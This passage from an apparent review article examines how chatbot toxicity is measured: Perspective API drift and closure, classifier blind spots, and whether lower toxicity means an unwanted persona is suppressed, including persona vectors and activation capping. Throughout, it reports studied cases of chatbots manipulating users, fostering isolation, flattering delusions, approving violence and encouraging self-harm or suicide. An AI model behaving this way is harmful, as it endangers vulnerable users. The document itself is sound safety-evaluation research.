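Two recent papers, both from 2026, follow the advice only in part. Saglam and Kalogerias reran all the older methods, citing drift as their reason. Surana and colleagues generated their own GPT-2 baseline instead of copying one, but gave no date in their description of the scoring. The missing date hardly affects their comparison of GPT-2 with DExperts if they scored both at about the same time, but it makes their figures harder to use in later work. Two papers are too few to show what is typical, and Hartmann and colleagues' survey of 241 papers does not show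 it either, because it sorted the papers by how they used Perspective and not by whether they dated their scores.

Researchers in other fields have also noticed this problem. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) relies mainly on ratings by GPT-4.1 and uses Perspective as a check. Contrary to the study's main result, Perspective's scores showed no change over time. The study attributes this to retraining and to Perspective's weaker performance in languages other than English. Retraining can explain the missing trend only if the texts were scored on different dates, since scoring them all at once would have put every year on the same scale.

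### What the closure makes impossible

The best remedy, scoring old and new text together, will stop working for Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and for higher usage limits in February 2026, so teams without access can no longer get it. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen, and that it will not help users move to another service.

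Once Jigsaw replaced the version of Perspective that Gehman and colleagues had used, nobody outside the company could reproduce their scores exactly. Researchers with access can still compare two texts on the same scale by scoring both with the current version, but only until Perspective closes at the end of 2026. After that, they won't be able to use Perspective to score a new method or to check whether a surprising result in an old paper came from the text or the classifier.

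Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 to preserve part of the record. They obtained scores for 5.9 million of about 6.2 million records. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive contains scores for all six production attributes and the time of each request. It leaves out the texts, partly for licensing reasons, so users have to match the scores to the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

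The archive is mainly useful as a fixed reference, because researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective as it was in mid-2026. The archive also includes 198,231 records from RTP, about two for each sentence, so it probably covers both the prompts and their original second halves. Together with the scores from 2020 and 2023, these records would give three measurements of the same text over six years and allow a much better study of drift than any so far.

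The archive is less useful for checking suppression methods. It includes datasets linked to PPLM, LM-Steer, DATG and RSA-Control, but its overview does not specify whether the records are prompts, training examples or generated text. The standard test generates 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, which makes 250,000 texts per method. The archive has only 440 records for PPLM, 1,507 for RSA-Control and 17,394 for LM-Steer, too few for a full set of results. It has 372,275 for DATG, which would be enough if they are generated text. It has no dataset linked to DExperts or UDDIA, so the older Cohere Labs release remains important for those two.

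Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release its models for each language. This would help far more than any archive, because researchers could score new text as well as look up old scores. Releasing only the final version would give researchers a common scale again, but they would need the versions from 2020 and 2021 to check the results from those years exactly.

### Whether the alternatives avoid the problem

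If researchers can save a copy of a classifier, they can use the same version for both measurements. Several of the obvious replacements allow this, but some have other weaknesses.

| Classifier or judge | Can researchers keep one version? | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes | Learned from Jigsaw's data |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | No | OpenAI can replace the model |
| Llama Guard | Yes | Results depend on the policy in the prompt |
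| LLM judge with open weights | Yes | Results depend on the prompt and settings |
| LLM judge run by a company | Only while the company offers it | Results depend on the prompt and settings |

Detoxify is the closest replacement for Perspective. It is open source, so two teams can use the same model years apart if they report which one they used. But it was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its definition of toxicity is similar to Perspective's. According to its documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, it rates swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intention. It also covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

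OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and convenient, but it has the same weakness as Perspective. Users request the model under a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can change the model it refers to. The list of 13 categories is also fixed. A field that moved from Perspective to this endpoint would again depend on one company's decisions about when to update the classifier and when to discontinue it.

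Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, solves this part of the problem because teams can download its weights. Its prompt contains a description of what counts as unsafe along with the text to classify, which makes it more flexible than Perspective. But two teams with the same model can get different results if their descriptions differ. Hartmann and colleagues object that researchers track versions of prompts no more carefully than companies track versions of models. Their criticism of current practice is fair, but this problem is much easier to fix, because a team can publish its prompt in an appendix, whereas it could never have published Perspective.

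LLM judges can also change between measurements. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan used Llama 3 8B Instruct as their judge, which others can download and run with the same question. Zhong and colleagues judged ROSE with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so nobody can repeat that evaluation exactly once OpenAI withdraws the version they used. Even with a saved model, random sampling can produce different answers to the same question, so researchers need to report the judge's settings as well as its prompt.

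Scores from a different classifier also can't be compared directly with earlier results. On a set of tweets, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those from OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Even strongly correlated scores aren't interchangeable. If one classifier always gave half the score of another, their correlation would be perfect, but a text that scored 0.8 on one would score 0.4 on the other and fall below the usual threshold. A team that wants to compare a new method with DExperts in 2027 will therefore have to obtain the text DExperts originally generated or run it again, then score both methods with the same saved classifier.

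## Harms that a toxicity classifier does not register

A lower toxicity score means safer text only if the classifier doesn't miss any important harm. Saving one version of a classifier doesn't prevent such misses, because the saved version makes the same mistakes every time.

A toxicity classifier can miss hostility that contains no rude words. It can also miss meaning that depends on the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation, because its only input is the text it scores. Some harms, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm in a kind voice, fall outside its definition of toxicity. The classifier can also wrongly flag harmless text, such as fiction. The table gives an example of each error. The self-harm example comes from *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and the others from *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*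 (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023).

| Kind of error | Example | Perspective score | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility without rude words | A librarian tells someone that their religious beliefs harm society | 0.11 | Toxic |
| Meaning that depends on context | A model finishes an insult that the prompt began | 0.05 | Toxic |
| Harm outside the definition | A chatbot jokingly encourages a user to self-harm | Not published, but the chatbot's average was low | Harmful |
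| False alarm | A story in which a friend tells a man that he looks like an idiot | 0.64 | Not toxic |

### Comments in the voices of 25 professions

Zheng and colleagues tested how well toxicity classifiers work on text unlike their training data. Any chatbot's toxicity filter will have to handle such text, because users' prompts can lead the chatbot into many kinds of writing. The researchers had GPT-3 write two sets of texts and compared classifiers with human raters on both.

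One set contained continuations of RTP prompts. The other came from a template in which someone with a given profession makes a "creative" statement during a heated conversation. The template also specified the topic and whether the statement should be controversial or "hateful, offensive, and aggressive". The 25 professions, four topics and two tones gave 200 prompts, and GPT-3 generated five comments for each. Because each comment is briefly in a character's voice, this set is closer to a test of personas than RTP is.

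Three crowd-workers labelled each text in a random sample, using Perspective's own definitions, and the majority decided. The researchers also trained a classifier of their own on about 28,000 comments from Civil Comments. They measured its performance with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, with recall $R$, the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags:

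$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| | RTP continuations | Profession comments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between Perspective and the raters (Cohen's kappa) | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Agreement among the raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| F1 of the researchers' own classifier | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The raters agreed with each other much more on the profession comments than on the RTP continuations, but Perspective agreed with them much less. Disagreement among the raters therefore can't explain Perspective's poor result. Missing context can't explain it either, because the raters judged each profession comment on its own, as Perspective did.

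The librarian calls someone's beliefs "misguided and harmful to society" without using a rude word. An administrative assistant who belittles someone's law degree scored 0.30, and a chef who calls sports a waste of time scored 0.31. The raters found all three comments toxic under a definition that includes disrespectful comments, whether or not they contain swearing. Some readers would call the librarian's remark ordinary disagreement.

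Part of the problem may be the usual threshold of 0.5. Zheng and colleagues published scores for ten profession comments, and the five that raters found toxic all scored below 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would have flagged four of those five and none of the harmless comments, which scored 0.28 or less. But any threshold low enough to flag the fifth, the librarian's, would also flag a dental assistant's joke about drilling teeth (0.20) and a balanced remark about religion (0.28). Ten selected examples can't show how common either problem is.

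A classifier learns any feature that correlates with toxicity in its training data, including irrelevant ones. One group of researchers gives the example of a forum where abusive posts contain more grammatical mistakes. To test this, they had GPT-3 add mistakes to the toxic comments in a training set and to the harmless comments in a test set. The resulting classifier labeled only 6% of the test comments correctly. This deliberately extreme case shows how a well-spoken character could get past a classifier trained on angry forum posts, though it doesn't show that Perspective relies on grammar.

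The researchers tried several training methods designed to make a classifier ignore such irrelevant features. None significantly improved results on the profession comments when tuned on the training data alone. Even when the researchers used samples of those comments to guide the tuning, the best F1 was only 0.22.

The prompts may not explain the whole gap between the two sets. The profession comments came from a newer version of GPT-3, because that version rarely produced toxic text when given RTP prompts. Still, an F1 of 0.16 is a strong reason not to assume that a classifier trained on web comments will work on text written in character.

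### Other measured misses

Hartmann and colleagues report similar failures on text written by people. In a 2025 study, Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. If a sample contained 100 uncivil tweets, for instance, a classifier with precision and recall of 0.33 would catch 33 of them, miss 67, and wrongly flag 67 civil tweets.

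An F1 of 0.33 is low partly because incivility was fairly rare. A threshold of zero flags every tweet, which gives perfect recall and a precision equal to the share $\pi$ of uncivil tweets, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. Since no threshold did better than 0.33, $\pi$ was at most about 20%. Incivility is also not quite the same as toxicity, but researchers who use toxicity scores to study personas are likewise using a classifier to measure something it wasn't built to detect.

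*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) studied a month of broadcasts from three news programmes. People perceived significant differences in civility between the programmes, but Perspective couldn't reliably tell them apart. Its scores were especially uninformative for text that people rated between civil and borderline. This is a problem for research on suppression, because a method that removes obvious insults leaves mostly text in that range.

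Hartmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit of commercial moderation services that some of them co-wrote. It found that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech that readers need background knowledge to understand. Language models can produce implicitly toxic text too, and classifiers miss much of it.

Even explicit abuse can get a low score in another language. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective has changed since then, but results on English prompts don't automatically apply to other languages.

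### Meaning that depends on the conversation

Perspective receives no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. In one RTP example, the prompt starts telling someone to get their head out of something, then promises to be polite. GPT-3 completes the phrase with "backside" and complains about being bossed around. Perspective scored the continuation alone at 0.05, but the raters, who saw the prompt, found it toxic. Researchers could score the prompt and continuation together, but then a rude prompt would raise the score of a harmless continuation.

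Praise can also be hostile in context. Chen and colleagues studied Comment Robert, a chatbot that comments unasked on posts on the Chinese social media platform Weibo. They collected 3,946 exchanges that users had submitted to a group called the Robert Victims Alliance. The chatbot's average toxicity and insult scores were low, but some users felt mocked when it repeatedly answered ordinary posts with exaggerated praise. The compliments contained nothing offensive, so a classifier could recognise the mockery only by comparing them with the posts. People who join a victims' group probably share the worst exchanges, so this sample can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

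Other harms build up over many messages. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations between adults and two companion chatbots, Character.AI and Replika, for signs that users relied too heavily on the chatbot for emotional support, such as difficulty ending a conversation or deferring to it on important decisions. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. A comforting reply may be appropriate on its own but harmful as part of a long series that encourages someone to withdraw from friends, and a classifier that scores each reply separately can't detect that pattern.

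Companion chatbots may also behave well at first and fail later. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions, with another model playing a user who tried to provoke harmful behaviour. On average, 9.8% of conversations with one reply were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of those with seven. Some increase is inevitable, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. But 84% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations were still safe after the first reply. A test like RTP, which checks only the model's first reply, would have missed those failures.

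### Only the first 501 characters

Perspective can also miss part of a single reply. According to a 2023 study by Talas and Hutchings, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit.

Perspective's 501-character limit is roughly 84 English words, at about six characters per word including the space. RTP's 20-token continuations are much shorter, so the limit doesn't affect the standard results. Most companion replies should also fit, since those in Nguyen and colleagues' data averaged 38 words, but their length varied widely and role-play replies can run to several paragraphs. Perspective would score only the first third of a 250-word reply, so it would not score a threat that a character makes to the user after two paragraphs of scene-setting.

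Researchers can split a long reply into pieces and score each one, but this removes even more context, and they then have to decide how to combine the scores. An average can hide one vicious sentence among many harmless ones. The highest score tends to rise with the number of pieces, just as the worst of 25 continuations is usually worse than the worst of ten.

### Harm in a kind voice

A companion chatbot can do serious harm while sounding supportive. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Character.AI with nine simulated users in 25 scenarios. They found that 35.7% of its replies were harmful, although the most common tones were neutral and caring. The share rose to 60.3% among replies that supported or mirrored a user who expressed an intention to do something risky. They conclude that harm often comes from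 unconditional emotional support rather than open hostility.

A harmful message can sound friendly. When a user complained that someone had taken away their sharp objects, the chatbot Comment Robert reassured them and jokingly suggested another way to hurt themselves. Jigsaw's threat attribute doesn't clearly apply, because the chatbot wasn't threatening to hurt anyone, and the reply was neither insulting nor profane.

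A kind persona doesn't make a chatbot safe for people in crisis. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes tests of Replika and three Character.AI characters, called Bully, Friend and Therapist. A conversation counted as highly harmful if it contained at least five red flags from the study's list. When simulated users were at the more advanced stage of crisis and making plans, 70% to 100% of conversations were highly harmful, depending on the user and the chatbot.

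Each of these rates comes from only ten conversations, so small differences mean little, but all four chatbots did badly. If a decoding-time method made the Bully speak like the Friend, the Bully's toxicity score would presumably fall, but a user in crisis might be in nearly as much danger as before.

### Which harms have an attribute

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists a broader range of harms. The researchers collected 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations that users posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. About 29% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot, which the researchers sorted into 13 types. GPT-4o labelled most of the excerpts, after the researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of 2,000.

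The table compares these types with Perspective's six production attributes, using the short definitions in the documentation of the *perspective package*, third-party software for using the service. The definition of a threat, for example, requires an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence. Toxicity and severe toxicity are general attributes, so they can also register a rude version of any behaviour in the table.

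| Harmful behaviour | Share of harmful excerpts | Closest attribute | What the attribute leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal abuse | 6.4% | Insult, profanity | Little |
| Biased opinion | 3.0% | Identity attack | Subtle stereotypes |
| Physical aggression | 8.0% | Threat | Approval of a user's violence |
| Antisocial behaviour | 10.0% | Threat | Encouraging theft and other non-violent crime |
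| Sexual misconduct | 16.3% | Profanity | Unwanted advances without obscene words |
| Disregard | 13.2% | Toxicity | Ignoring a user's distress |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | None | Everything |
| Control | 6.2% | None | Everything |
| Substance abuse | 4.5% | None | Everything |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | None | Everything |
| Manipulation | 3.5% | None | Everything |
| Infidelity | 3.0% | None | Everything |
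| Self-harm and suicide | 2.9% | None | Everything |

Seven of the 13 types of harm, which make up 43% of the harmful excerpts, have no matching Perspective attribute. Only verbal abuse and biased opinion, which make up 9%, match an attribute closely. The other four match only in part. For example, when a user asked whether it was all right to hit their brother with a belt, Replika answered that it was fine with it. The reply approves of violence but doesn't threaten it. Perspective's experimental attribute for sexually explicit text detects references to sex, but not whether the user agreed to the conversation.

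These percentages describe what Reddit users chose to share about an older chatbot, so they don't measure how common each harm is in ordinary use. But they do show that a toxicity classifier can miss important harms, at least in companion chatbots. None of the six attributes covers encouraging suicide, which is among the rarest types in the table and probably the most dangerous.

Newer models and classifiers have the same weakness. Liao and colleagues used these 13 types to test ten chatbots from 2024 to 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna was the safest overall, with unsafe behaviour in an average of 3.8% of conversations, but its rate was 27% for infidelity, in which a companion suggests that it is romantically involved with someone else. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who felt deeply hurt by this.

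The researchers also tested whether safety classifiers could identify each type in a chatbot's replies. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had an F1 of zero for disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, even with all 13 types in their instructions, though they may have flagged some of these replies under another type. Three general-purpose LLM judges had average F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.48 across the four types, and a classifier that the researchers trained for this task reached 0.56.

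The purpose-built classifier may have had an advantage, because its training and test examples both came from the researchers' own simulated conversations. Its F1 for disregard, in which a companion ignores someone's feelings, was still only 0.24, so this harm seems difficult to recognise even for a classifier trained to do it.

### False alarms on harmless text

Perspective can also give high scores to text that harms nobody. In an example story from Zheng and colleagues, a man named Alan feels embarrassed after a friend says that he looks like an idiot. The passage scored 0.64, although the insult is a character's speech and the story is about how it affected Alan. A disapproving account of passengers who swore about the president scored 0.60, and the raters found neither text toxic.

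Counterspeech causes a similar problem, because people who argue against hateful language often quote it. Hartmann and colleagues report that classifiers label such replies hateful and that Perspective too often flags slurs that a group has reclaimed. Perspective receives no information about the speaker, so it can't distinguish a gay man's joke about himself from a stranger's attack.

High scores on ordinary comments are also less reliable than they look. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only half of its participants agreed when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic. With other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. Some of these false alarms are therefore comments that one group finds harmless and another does not.

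Jigsaw's severe toxicity attribute partly solves the problem of friendly swearing. *aiXamine* explains that the attribute leaves out milder uses of strong language that may not be malicious. Most studies ignore it, however, so a method can improve its result by making a foul-mouthed but affectionate character speak politely. Ignoring the attribute also adds to the false alarms that remain after strong suppression, when most of the real abuse is gone.

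### What Perspective was built to do

Much of this criticism concerns tasks that Jigsaw didn't build Perspective for. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists three uses for the scores: giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators review comments, and letting readers filter them. A moderator can overrule a false alarm, and a newspaper's comment section has little need to detect a chatbot that manipulates a lonely user over several weeks. Detecting manipulation and misinformation also requires different evidence from detecting insults, so a comment classifier can reasonably leave them out.

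Overt abuse is also harmful. When one Replika user asked what the chatbot had learned about them, it replied that they were a failure. Zhang and colleagues found 658 excerpts with verbal abuse and another 314 with biased opinions, including a call to kill gay and transgender people. A decoding-time method that made such replies rarer would help users even if it did not reduce manipulation.

Perspective may be no worse than its competitors. Hartmann and colleagues note that it detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, although all of them did poorly. They also point out that its failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, while closed commercial services offer no comparable evidence.

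Toxicity classifiers are useful for measuring overt abuse, but a low toxicity score isn't evidence that a chatbot rarely manipulates its users or encourages self-harm. To measure how often it does, researchers need a judge model that reads the whole conversation and is instructed to look for those harms, and they need people to check a sample of its verdicts.

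## Whether less toxic text means the persona is suppressed

The argument's last premise is that a model that writes less toxic text is also less likely to speak or act as the unwanted persona. Whether this is true depends a lot on the persona. Researchers have begun to measure personas directly instead of inferring them from toxicity.

### Three claims and two characters

A lower toxicity score can support three claims of increasing strength. The first is that the classifier flags fewer continuations of one set of prompts. The second is that the model's output is less toxic in general, including on untested prompts. The third is that the unwanted persona is less likely to appear in any form, rude or polite. Most experiments with decoding-time methods test only the first claim.

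Two invented characters show how far apart these claims can be. One is a sailor who swears in every sentence and means well. When a lonely user complains about a family quarrel, he tells them to call their damn sister, because the stupid woman misses them. The other is a courteous manipulator. He answers the same complaint by regretting, very politely, that the sister has never understood the user, and suggests telling her nothing in future. Suppose a model speaks as each of them half the time, with these invented toxicity scores:

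| | Sailor | Manipulator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| A method that removes swearwords | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| A method that removes the manipulator | 0.80 | Never appears | 0.80 |

Removing the swearwords cuts the average toxicity score by 82%, but the sailor persona remains and the model manipulates users as often as before. Removing the manipulator, the only harmful persona of the two, raises the average by 88%. A team that chose between these methods by toxicity score would therefore choose the one that leaves the harmful persona in place.

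The example is deliberately extreme. Many unwanted characters are both rude and malicious, and for them a lower toxicity score may well accompany a weaker persona. Experiments are needed to measure how closely toxicity scores track persona strength.

### ChatGPT under 90 personas

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, measured how much a persona changes the toxicity score. They used the system prompt to make the March 2023 version of ChatGPT speak as 90 personas, from Nelson Mandela to "a nasty person", and scored about half a million replies with Perspective. In one test, ChatGPT continued 2,000 RTP prompts as each persona. In the other, it answered requests such as "Say something bad about" followed by one of more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions and professions.

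| Persona | Score on RTP continuations | Score on requests about people, groups and other subjects | Share of hostile requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.09 | 0.06 | 17% |
| Businesspeople | 0.11 | 0.15 | 52% |
| Dictators | 0.16 | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.42 | 0.62 | 96% |
| A nasty person | 0.53 | 0.63 | 92% |

With a dictator's persona, ChatGPT scored 1.8 times as high as without one on RTP and 3.6 times as high on the requests. The two ratios were measured differently, so they don't show that RTP misses half of the effect. The RTP figure uses one continuation per prompt, while the other uses the highest score among five replies to requests that explicitly asked for something negative. Averaged over all personas, the score was 0.28 for "Say something bad about" and 0.17 for the neutral "Say something about". Taking the highest of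 five can also widen the gap between personas, because an occasionally hostile character is scored on its worst reply, while a consistently polite one has no bad reply to select.

Comparisons within a column are fair, and they also suggest that RTP is the less sensitive test. On the requests, ChatGPT scored 0.35 as Richard Nixon and 0.13 as Nelson Mandela. On RTP, the scores were 0.13 and 0.11, probably because half a sentence about something else gives a politician little occasion to voice his opinions. If a decoding-time method replaced the Nixon persona with the Mandela persona, the RTP score would fall by only 0.02, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

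However, the study also gives good evidence for the premise. RTP clearly registered the personas defined as bad or nasty, with scores of 0.42 and 0.53. Deshpande and colleagues also asked an older OpenAI model for the probability that each persona was "bad", and it had a correlation of 0.7 with the persona's average toxicity. A toxicity score therefore carries information about character, at least when the model associates that character with abuse. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) also found significantly higher toxicity for personas such as "a nasty person", so the pattern isn't limited to one old chatbot. That study relied on Perspective too, and warns that the service may miss nuances specific to Chinese society.

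### How a score can fall while the persona stays

More refusals can lower the average toxicity score even if the persona's answers stay just as hostile. Suppose a hostile character answers 90% of requests with text that scores 0.60 and refuses the rest with an apology that scores 0.05, for an average of 0.545. If a method raises the refusal rate to 70% but leaves the answers unchanged, the average drops 61% to 0.215. Users benefit from getting fewer hostile answers, but someone who sends the same request five times would still get at least one 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$).

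Deshpande and colleagues avoided this confusion by reporting the share of requests answered separately from the toxicity of the answers. Personas differed more in the share answered, which was 86% for dictators and 13% for no persona, than in the toxicity score. Most tests on base models have no equivalent figure, because base models usually continue the text rather than refuse.

Changing the topic can lower the toxicity score in the same way, as in PREADD's shift from an abusive complaint about a jacket to the jacket's resale price. The speaker's contempt may return as soon as the text goes back to the old topic.

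Hostile text can score below 0.5, the usual threshold for toxicity, if its wording is politer. Speaking as Genghis Khan, ChatGPT called the members of a modern profession charlatans who would be crushed under the hooves of his horse. Perspective scored this at 0.43. As Idi Amin, it called an international organisation a bunch of troublemakers and told it to pack up and leave, which scored 0.29. The persona is obvious in both replies. Deshpande and colleagues picked them to illustrate different score ranges, so they don't show how common such cases are.

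An experiment in the opposite direction gives a better idea. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, wanted chatbots to play villains more convincingly. They used the same kind of contrast as the prompt-based suppression methods, but in reverse. One prompt contained the full description of the character and the other left out the immoral parts. With $z^{\text{full}}$ and $z^{\text{clean}}$ for the two sets of logits, the new logits were

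$$z^{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{full}} - z^{\text{clean}})$$

with $\alpha$ = 1, which makes the tokens that express the character's immorality more likely. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, scored how faithfully the model played each character, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, checked every utterance.

| | Fidelity to immoral characters | Utterances flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary decoding | 6.39 | 0.30% |
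| Qwen3 8B, with contrast | 14.38 | 0.69% |
| Mistral Small, ordinary decoding | 15.78 | 0.22% |
| Mistral Small, with contrast | 24.38 | 0.50% |

The villains became much more like their descriptions, yet Llama Guard still passed more than 99% of what they said. A low rate of flagged text is therefore no evidence that a villain is absent. The change in the rate is more informative, because the rate roughly doubled on both models as the characters came through more strongly. Llama Guard detects unsafe content, not rudeness, and most of these utterances were harmless fiction, so it was probably right to pass them.

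### How long the suppression lasts

Whether the persona is suppressed also depends on how the model is run. A decoding-time method leaves the persona in the weights, so a toxicity score describes the model only with the method applied. This limitation is minor for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, where users can't switch the method off, but serious for a model with downloadable weights, which anyone can run without the added code.

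A persona can also fade without any intervention. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed models with assigned personas through long conversations. At first they were more likely than models without a persona to comply with harmful requests, but they refused more as the conversation went on and moved towards the ordinary model's behaviour. Researchers who test a method late in a conversation therefore need to compare the treated model with an untreated one at the same point. Otherwise they may credit the method with a change that would have happened anyway.

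### Measuring a trait directly

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a more direct approach in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. Lambert describes how researchers extract one. They start with a name and a short description of the trait, such as sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. A large language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that brings the trait out and one that discourages it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers record its activations at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of each answer. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

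$$v = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_j$$

Here $S^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait, $S^-$ is the set that do not, and $a_i$ is the average activation for answer $i$. To suppress the trait, the software subtracts a multiple of the vector from the activation $h$ at every token:

$$h \leftarrow h - c\,v$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The average is (3, 1) when the model flatters and (1, 1) when it gives honest advice, so the persona vector is (2, 0). Subtracting this vector with $c$ = 1 changes an activation of (2.5, 4) to (0.5, 4). This lowers the first number, which separated flattery from honesty, and leaves the second, which might represent the topic, unchanged. Real activations have thousands of numbers and don't separate this cleanly.

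The method needs only a description of a trait, so it can target a courteous trait as easily as a rude one. The evaluation also fits the persona claim better. An LLM judge scores how strongly each answer expresses the described trait and, separately, how coherent the answer is. The coherence score is essential because gibberish would also score low on a trait like flattery.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied the method to sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts) on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without steering, trait expression was between 4% and 34%. Subtracting the vectors during generation brought it below 6%, and coherence stayed above 89% in all but one case. Subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama 3.1 8B at the highest strength reduced coherence to 40%, so the low trait score in that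 case is weak evidence that the trait was suppressed.

That test was fairly easy because nobody had asked these models to be sycophantic. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder one. The researchers told models in the system prompt to adopt an unwanted persona, then subtracted twice the persona vector at one layer while the models answered 30 questions. They did this only to find the best layer for a different method. The table shows trait expression for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale from 0 to 100.

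| Persona in the system prompt | No steering | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 100 | 57 |
| Hallucinating | 87 | 62 |
| Impolite | 88 | 55 |
| Apathetic | 98 | 65 |
| Evil | 86 | 18 |

Subtraction weakened every persona, but most were still clearly present. On Gemma 4 12B, the hallucinating persona barely changed, from 97 to 95. If anything, these figures overstate the effect, because the layers were chosen partly for a large reduction on the same questions. A stronger subtraction might weaken the personas further, with some loss of coherence. This evidence suggests that steering works well for keeping a trait from appearing unprompted, but much less well when the model is instructed to show it.

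### Keeping the model close to the assistant

Developers using persona vectors have to name every unwanted trait in advance. Lu and colleagues, who measured how models drift from the assistant persona in conversation, tried instead to keep models in the wanted persona. They had models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each, then averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average across the roles, so it points from other characters in general towards the assistant.

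Their method, activation capping, intervenes only when a model has moved too far along this axis. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how assistant-like the activation $h$ is, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 5. An activation with a projection of 7 doesn't change, because $7 - 5 = 2$ and the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0. An activation with a projection of 2 gets three times $v$ added, which raises its projection to 5. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which was close to the assistant's average. They capped activations in 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

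When Lu and colleagues tested persona prompts with harmful questions, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some rose slightly. The rate of harmful answers was originally 65% to 89%, so a 60% cut would still leave a considerable rate of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the cap using these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

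In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to be a broker who trades in inside information. Without capping, it gave unethical advice in character. With capping, it still accepted the role and kept the broker's name and manner, but it dropped his aims and refused the requests or suggested lawful alternatives. Under a strict reading of the persona claim, this would be a failure because the broker still appears, though it is the result most developers want from suppression.

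The conversations in which nobody asked for a bad character are more worrying. A simulated user told Qwen that they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness and that their family was worried about them. Qwen was cautious at first, but as the user pressed on, it began to assure them that they were not losing touch with reality and called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another conversation, a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience increasingly withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with them forever and never suggested that they talk to anybody else. Llama 3.3 70B claimed a special bond with a distressed user before it encouraged their suicidal thoughts.

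When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the models hedged about consciousness, suggested contact with other people and recognised the signs of serious distress. These are individual cases with simulated users, who could not react to the changed replies, and Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped answers were the best possible. But the cases show a decoding-time method reducing harm that a toxicity classifier would probably not have detected.

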